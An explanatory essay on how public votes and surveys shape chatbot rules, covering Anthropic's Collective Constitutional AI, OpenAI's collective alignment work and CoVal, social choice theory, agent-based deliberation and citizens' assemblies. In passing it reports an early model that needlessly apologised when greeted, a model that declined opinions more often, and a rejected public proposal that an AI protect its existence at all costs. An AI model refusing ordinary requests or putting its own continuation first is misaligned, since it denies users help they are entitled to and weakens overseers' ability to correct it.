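Companies and governments can ask the public for a target instead of choosing one themselves. A collective input process gathers many people's views and combines them to decide how a model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have each run one, asking participants how a chatbot should answer rather than what they themselves believe.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

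In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, used public votes to write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. *Recruitment.* A survey company found 1,002 US adults who together matched the population in age, gender, income and region. All of them had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.
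2. *Voting.* On Polis, an online platform, participants could agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. *Moderation.* The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, nonsensical or repetitive, which left 275.
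4. *Selection.* Software divided the participants into two groups of people who had voted alike. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other group that agreed. They kept the statements with the highest scores.
5. *Training.* The researchers reworded the surviving statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained a model on them.

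They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This meant a statement needed a score of about 0.72, which it could reach with 85% agreement in each group (0.85 × 0.85). A statement supported by everyone in the larger group (708 people) and 70% of the smaller group (386 people) would have scored 0.70 and failed, even though 89% of all participants would have agreed with it.

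Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives examples of statements that did not qualify. One was that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two groups disagreed about both, so neither qualified. A third, that AI should not be trained on the principles of DEI, failed because too few people supported it overall.

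The public's finished document had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half of the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

To see what difference this made, the researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They then tested whether each model would fall back on stereotypes when a question couldn't be answered from the text provided. The model with the public's constitution had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, and the difference was largest for disability and physical appearance. The two models did about equally well in maths and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

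Anthropic called the difference in bias clear but small. It is still some reassurance for anyone who fears that public input would give a model the public's prejudices. Although the participants wanted the model to be impartial, both models' answers to questions from Pew surveys were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public's model matched every political group 2 to 3 points less closely than the other model did, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

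Anthropic published the votes, the constitution and a long list of its own judgement calls. It described the work as preliminary and did not promise to use the public's principles in Claude.

### What the vote left open

Those judgement calls show how much the team still had to decide after people had voted. Participants had submitted several versions of some ideas, and the team merged three statements against racism and other prejudice into one principle. In this kind of training, the software repeatedly picks a principle at random and selects whichever of two answers fits it better, so three separate principles would have come up three times as often as one. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and was not sure it had made the right choice.

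Engineers also had to decide how strongly the model should avoid harm. An early version replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving harmlessness examples less weight in training. The participants had not voted on how to weigh caution against helpfulness, though nobody would want the apologetic version. Huang and colleagues note that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

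The principles were often vague. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) criticise phrases such as "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable" because they give a model little to act on. They point out that vague wording helps legislators agree on a law, since each can read it in their own way. A high cut-off for agreement probably makes a public constitution vaguer for the same reason.

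No institution settles what a vague principle means for a chatbot, as courts and agencies do for a vague law. He et al. had five models judge whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The choice of model to interpret a public constitution may therefore affect the answers as much as some of the votes do.

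### OpenAI's survey

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI avoided some of this vagueness by asking about particular answers. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking read the document and rank the same responses. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

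The 80% figure measures how often participants agreed with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking based on the Model Spec, which the participants never saw. OpenAI warns that another model might interpret the document differently, and that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced its rankings. The result suggests that OpenAI's defaults weren't far from what these people wanted, but it doesn't show that 80% of them would approve of the rules.

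Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt, postpone or reject. The website LLMBase reports that one adopted change clarified which political discussion the rules allow. OpenAI refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because it feared large-scale political targeting. It also postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

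OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the participants on political content. Someone reading one tailored message may find it harmless, and can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to each of ten million voters. But the company could have explained this risk to the participants and asked them again. It also did not check its final proposals with them.

### From rankings to reasons

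In January 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset built from the same study. A ranking shows which response someone preferred but not why, so participants had also rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026).

One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted the model to cite real trials, give arguments on both sides and take seriously the possibility that people would work less. They did not want it to take a one-sided stance or hint that poor people are lazy. A developer can check an answer against each of these preferences, and critics can dispute any of them.

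The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. For example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the shorter version, the model should avoid personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. That affirmation is itself a moral opinion, which many people hold but the parent may not share.

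The researchers tested the criteria by having 982 people rank new responses. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better than they predicted individual preferences, matching it on about three-quarters of comparisons.

Hitzig and colleagues score each criterion in the full dataset by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at +6 on average gets 6 × 2, or 12. One that a single participant wrote and rated at +10 gets 10 × 1, or 10. Simply adding up the ratings would give 96 and 10, so the fourth root gives much more relative weight to criteria that few people rated. The researchers say there is "no single 'correct' way to aggregate preferences".

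### The counting rule can choose the winner

A small example shows how much the method of combining votes matters. A group of 600 people and a group of 400 vote on two statements about a chatbot. In the larger group, 90% agree with the first statement and 60% with the second. In the smaller group, 30% agree with the first and 60% with the second.

| Rule | First statement | Second statement | Winner |
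|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 1,000 people who agree | 66% | 60% | First |
| Agreement rates of the two groups multiplied | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | Second |
| The same, after dividing the larger group into two | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 | First |

A simple majority rule counts every vote equally. Multiplication, the rule used in Collective Constitutional AI, favours statements that both groups can accept. It also gives each member of the smaller group more influence. If one of them changed from disagreeing with the first statement to agreeing, the score would rise 4.5 times as much as if someone in the larger group did the same.

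In the last row, the software splits the larger group into two that vote alike on these statements but differ on others. The votes are the same, but the first statement now wins because its supporters count as two groups. A developer who multiplies agreement rates therefore has to justify the number of groups as well as the rule.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. That fits a simple vote better than it fits multiplying the groups' levels of agreement, which lets a large minority with its own group block a statement. But the description is fair for smaller minorities. If 20 of the 1,000 participants shared a religion but otherwise mostly agreed with the larger group, the software would probably put them in that group, where their objections would hardly affect the score.

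### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose using its conditions to judge how AI systems respond to the public. They criticise Collective Constitutional AI for having no formal guarantees. Its multiplication rule is simple enough to check against several of their conditions by hand:

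- *Majority criterion.* If most people prefer one option to another, the other should not win. Suppose everyone in the group of 600 agrees with one statement and 10% agree with a rival, while 5% of the group of 400 agree with the first and everyone there agrees with the rival. At least 540 people support only the first statement, but it loses by 0.05 to 0.10. The rule therefore breaks this condition.
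- *Pareto efficiency.* If some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the other should not win. The rule satisfies this, apart from ties, because the preferred statement has at least as much support in every group.
- *Participation.* Nobody should get a worse result by taking part. With fixed groups, a vote can't hurt the statement it supports in a contest between two. But Polis forms the groups from the votes, so one more participant might cause it to divide a group and hand victory to the statement that person opposed.
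- *Proportionality.* A group with 40% of the people should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions. Suppose the two groups support entirely different statements and a constitution has room for ten. A proportional rule would take six from the larger group and four from the smaller. A simple majority would take all ten from the larger group, and multiplication would give every statement a score of zero.

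The last case resembles what happened to the statements about the common good and individual liberty. A proportional constitution might have included both and left the model to deal with the conflict between them. Multiplication removed both, so the constitution didn't contain the conflict but also gave no guidance on it. People who want a constitution to reflect the public's disagreements have a reason to prefer including both statements, while people who want clear rules have a reason to prefer leaving both out.

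Rankings like those in OpenAI's survey can also fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose a chatbot can recommend a minimum wage, explain both sides or decline to answer. A third of people prefer these options in that order. Another third prefer explaining, then declining, then recommending. The rest prefer declining, then recommending, then explaining. Two-thirds of people then prefer recommending to explaining, two-thirds prefer explaining to declining, and two-thirds prefer declining to recommending. Whichever option the developer chooses, there is another that most people prefer.

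In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such problems can't be fully avoided. When people rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings can meet all three of these conditions: it always follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and it doesn't let one person dictate the result. Some methods can still be better than others, but a developer has to choose which condition to give up, and can explain that choice before seeing which option would win.

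Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median, or middle answer, to set numerical thresholds because it limits the influence of extreme answers and of people who exaggerate to get their way. Suppose a company asks five people how many times worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, and they say 2, 5, 9, 20 and 1,000. The average is about 207, but the median is 9, and it would still be 9 if the last person said a million.

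### Agents that deliberate for people

Voting on statements doesn't give people much chance to hear each other's reasons, and discussion takes time that most people don't have. In November 2026 researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether AI agents could discuss policy on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, recruited 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities on subjects such as AI and privacy. Each person tried three processes in random order:

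- *Direct discussion.* The participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented people.
- *Pluralistic agents.* An AI agent interviewed the participant, then represented them in a discussion with the other agents.
- *Single AI.* One model interviewed the participant and decided on a budget by itself.

On average, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, direct discussion scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the single AI, and the agents scored 0.26 higher than the single AI. The agents therefore recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion (0.26 ÷ 0.38). They also recovered 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The agents recovered only about 58% of the satisfaction gap when it was calculated from the direct ratings, adjusted in the same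 way.

The benchmark discussion had only one human in it, so the study can't show how the agents compare with a real meeting. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to choose between agents and a discussion with other people. They mostly thought their agents had represented them accurately, although one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". Participants changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and by 15.4 when they took part themselves.

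In 5,947 simulated discussions, the final budget was closer to a person's preference if they had told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the other four models. A public process that used such agents could favour people who know how to instruct them or can pay for a better one. The organisers could give everyone the same model and limit the length of messages, but Anthis and colleagues have not tested whether such limits work.

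The researchers had first asked agents to write policies in ordinary language, and the agents agreed at the first opportunity every time. They showed real disagreement only when they had to divide a fixed budget. This is more evidence that people can easily agree on general principles and still disagree about trade-offs, although the agents were only simulated people. A company could learn more by asking participants to choose between balance and directness than by asking whether they support each one.

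### Constitutions that record disagreement

A constitution could also state openly where people disagree. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose this for publicly owned national models, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. The committee would mark each provision in one of three ways:

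- *Settled*, if deliberation has produced agreement.
- *Contested*, if people still disagree about values after an informed discussion. The constitution would then include a main version and at least one minority version with equal standing.
- *Underdetermined*, if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter to those who apply it, for example because the law differs between countries.

A provision on whether a chatbot may recommend a minimum wage would probably be contested. The main version might say that the chatbot should explain both sides, and the minority version that it should recommend a policy when the evidence is strong. A developer could follow the main version by default and offer the minority version as a setting. Later committees could see whether the same people were repeatedly in the minority. The same committee would have to draft both versions, because Beltoft and colleagues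 worry that a separate body would write the minority version less well.

The researchers have tested the process only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. They assumed that the developers, who made up half of the committee, were all honest. The constitution stayed at least 90% free of harmful provisions in nearly every run until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, it stayed safe however many citizens acted in bad faith.

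That protection depends on the assumption about developers, which would be false for a company that wanted to favour one party. The simulation also labels every provision as harmful or harmless in advance, but people who disagree about abortion or free speech disagree about which provisions are harmful. The results are therefore some evidence of how well a committee could resist sabotage, but little evidence of how fairly it would treat sincere opponents.

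### Who takes part and who writes the questions

All of these processes left people out. Anthropic's screening excluded Americans who had not been discussing generative AI, at a time when many had never heard of ChatGPT. The organisers screened people because participants in unscreened trials had submitted statements that made no sense. But employers can still use a model to judge job applications from people who don't follow AI. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and Anthis and colleagues recruited from an online survey platform, which leaves out people who don't use one.

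Organisers can fix some of this by translating the material, paying participants and explaining the subject first. They can also recruit extra people from small groups. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to measure the group's views with any precision. If the organisers recruited 200 members and gave each of their votes less weight, they could learn what the group thought without giving it extra influence over the overall result.

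A national sample is a poor basis for a global product. Anthropic asked only Americans. OpenAI asked people in many countries, but about a third of them lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. A company could instead run a separate process in each country and set different defaults for each. OpenAI mentions multiple defaults as a possibility for later work. They would suit questions such as how to discuss a country's monarchy, but would give national majorities more power over people with unpopular views. A company would therefore still need some protections that apply everywhere.

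Organisers also influence the result through the questions they ask. OpenAI selected the requests and generated the responses, so participants could only rank the answers they were given. Participants also judged each request separately, without having to weigh one principle against another. Neither company asked whether it should build the model, although Bachmann and colleagues treat that as the first decision the public should help make.

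Open submissions reduce the organisers' control, but someone still has to moderate them. He and colleagues give "The AI must protect its existence at all costs" as an example of an unserious or harmful proposal. They warn that processes like this one have no good way to tell bad faith from a sincere but unpopular view. The person who wrote that statement may have been joking or may have believed it. Publishing the removed statements, as the organisers did with their data, lets outsiders check for political favouritism, and allowing appeals to someone independent would add a further check.

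### Sponsors who can ignore the result

A company that asks the public for advice can take only the parts it likes and still present its rules as the public's choice. Critics call this participation washing. OpenAI describes its collective alignment work as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but its own staff decided which of the public's proposals to adopt. The company also wrote that public input was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules, which developers and users can't override.

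Beltoft and colleagues borrow a scale from Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of citizen participation by how much power they give people. At the bottom, officials stage a consultation to justify a decision they have already made. In the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, they listen but don't have to act. At the top, citizens share or control the decision. OpenAI's survey belongs in the middle. Anthropic's participants had more control because their votes largely determined the constitution of a model, though only a research model.

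Consultation has some value even when the people consulted don't make the decision. OpenAI changed some rules because of its survey, and critics can use its published data to see where it didn't follow people's wishes. A company may know about legal or safety problems that participants don't, which is another reason to let it veto dangerous proposals, but not to let it make the final decision on political balance.

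A company could answer the charge by making the participants' vote binding. Before anyone voted, it would publish the questions, the counting rule and the level of support a proposal needed. For example, it could promise to adopt any rule about political answers that 70% of each main group supported, unless the rule was illegal or dangerous. If it used that exception, it would have to explain why to an outside body that could overrule it. This would stop the company from waiting for the result before deciding whether the public's opinion counted.

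Binding mandates make the earlier objections more serious. A badly chosen sample does limited damage if it only advises a company, but much more if the company has to obey it. Participants may also choose carelessly after seeing a question for two minutes, and nobody can vote them out.

### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies try to meet these objections by giving a small group more time. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts and opposing campaigners, discuss the evidence with trained facilitators and make recommendations. Unlike the people who ranked OpenAI's responses, they can ask what would happen if everyone received tailored political messages, and change their minds after hearing the answer.

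The Canadian province of British Columbia used an assembly to review its voting system in 2004. The government wrote to 23,034 people, and 1,715 of them volunteered. A lottery then chose 158 of the volunteers. The assembly recommended a new system, which the government put to a referendum in 2005, as it had promised. The proposal needed 60% of the vote overall and a majority in 60% of the districts. It won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the overall vote, so the old system stayed.

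The government could not quietly drop the proposal, a guarantee that participants in either company's process did not have. But the government had also set the 60% threshold, and the proposal would have passed with a simple majority. Only about 7% of the people invited by lottery volunteered, and they probably cared more about politics than the rest. Organisers can balance volunteers by age, sex and region, but correcting for interest in the subject is harder.

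An AI company would also face a problem of scale. A chatbot answers questions on thousands of subjects and its model may change every few months, while an assembly can take most of a year to consider one issue. An assembly would be better used to settle a few general matters, such as whether a chatbot should ever recommend a policy or when it should leave out a minority view. A smaller standing panel could then hear complaints about particular answers, and surveys could show whether the wider public agreed with the panel's decisions.

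An assembly for the whole world would have to be very large or leave most countries out. In 2021 a Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lottery to discuss climate change. If seats were proportional to population, an assembly of that size would usually include no one from Denmark, which has less than 0.1% of the world's people. Organisers could hold national assemblies and send delegates from each to a global one, but they would have to decide whether Denmark and India should have the same number of delegates.

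Companies may not agree to obey an assembly, since a competitor that kept control of its own chatbot could change it faster. A government could remove that disadvantage by requiring every large company to take part. But the government would also gain influence over who ran the assembly and which experts its members heard, so the organisers would need to be independent of the government.
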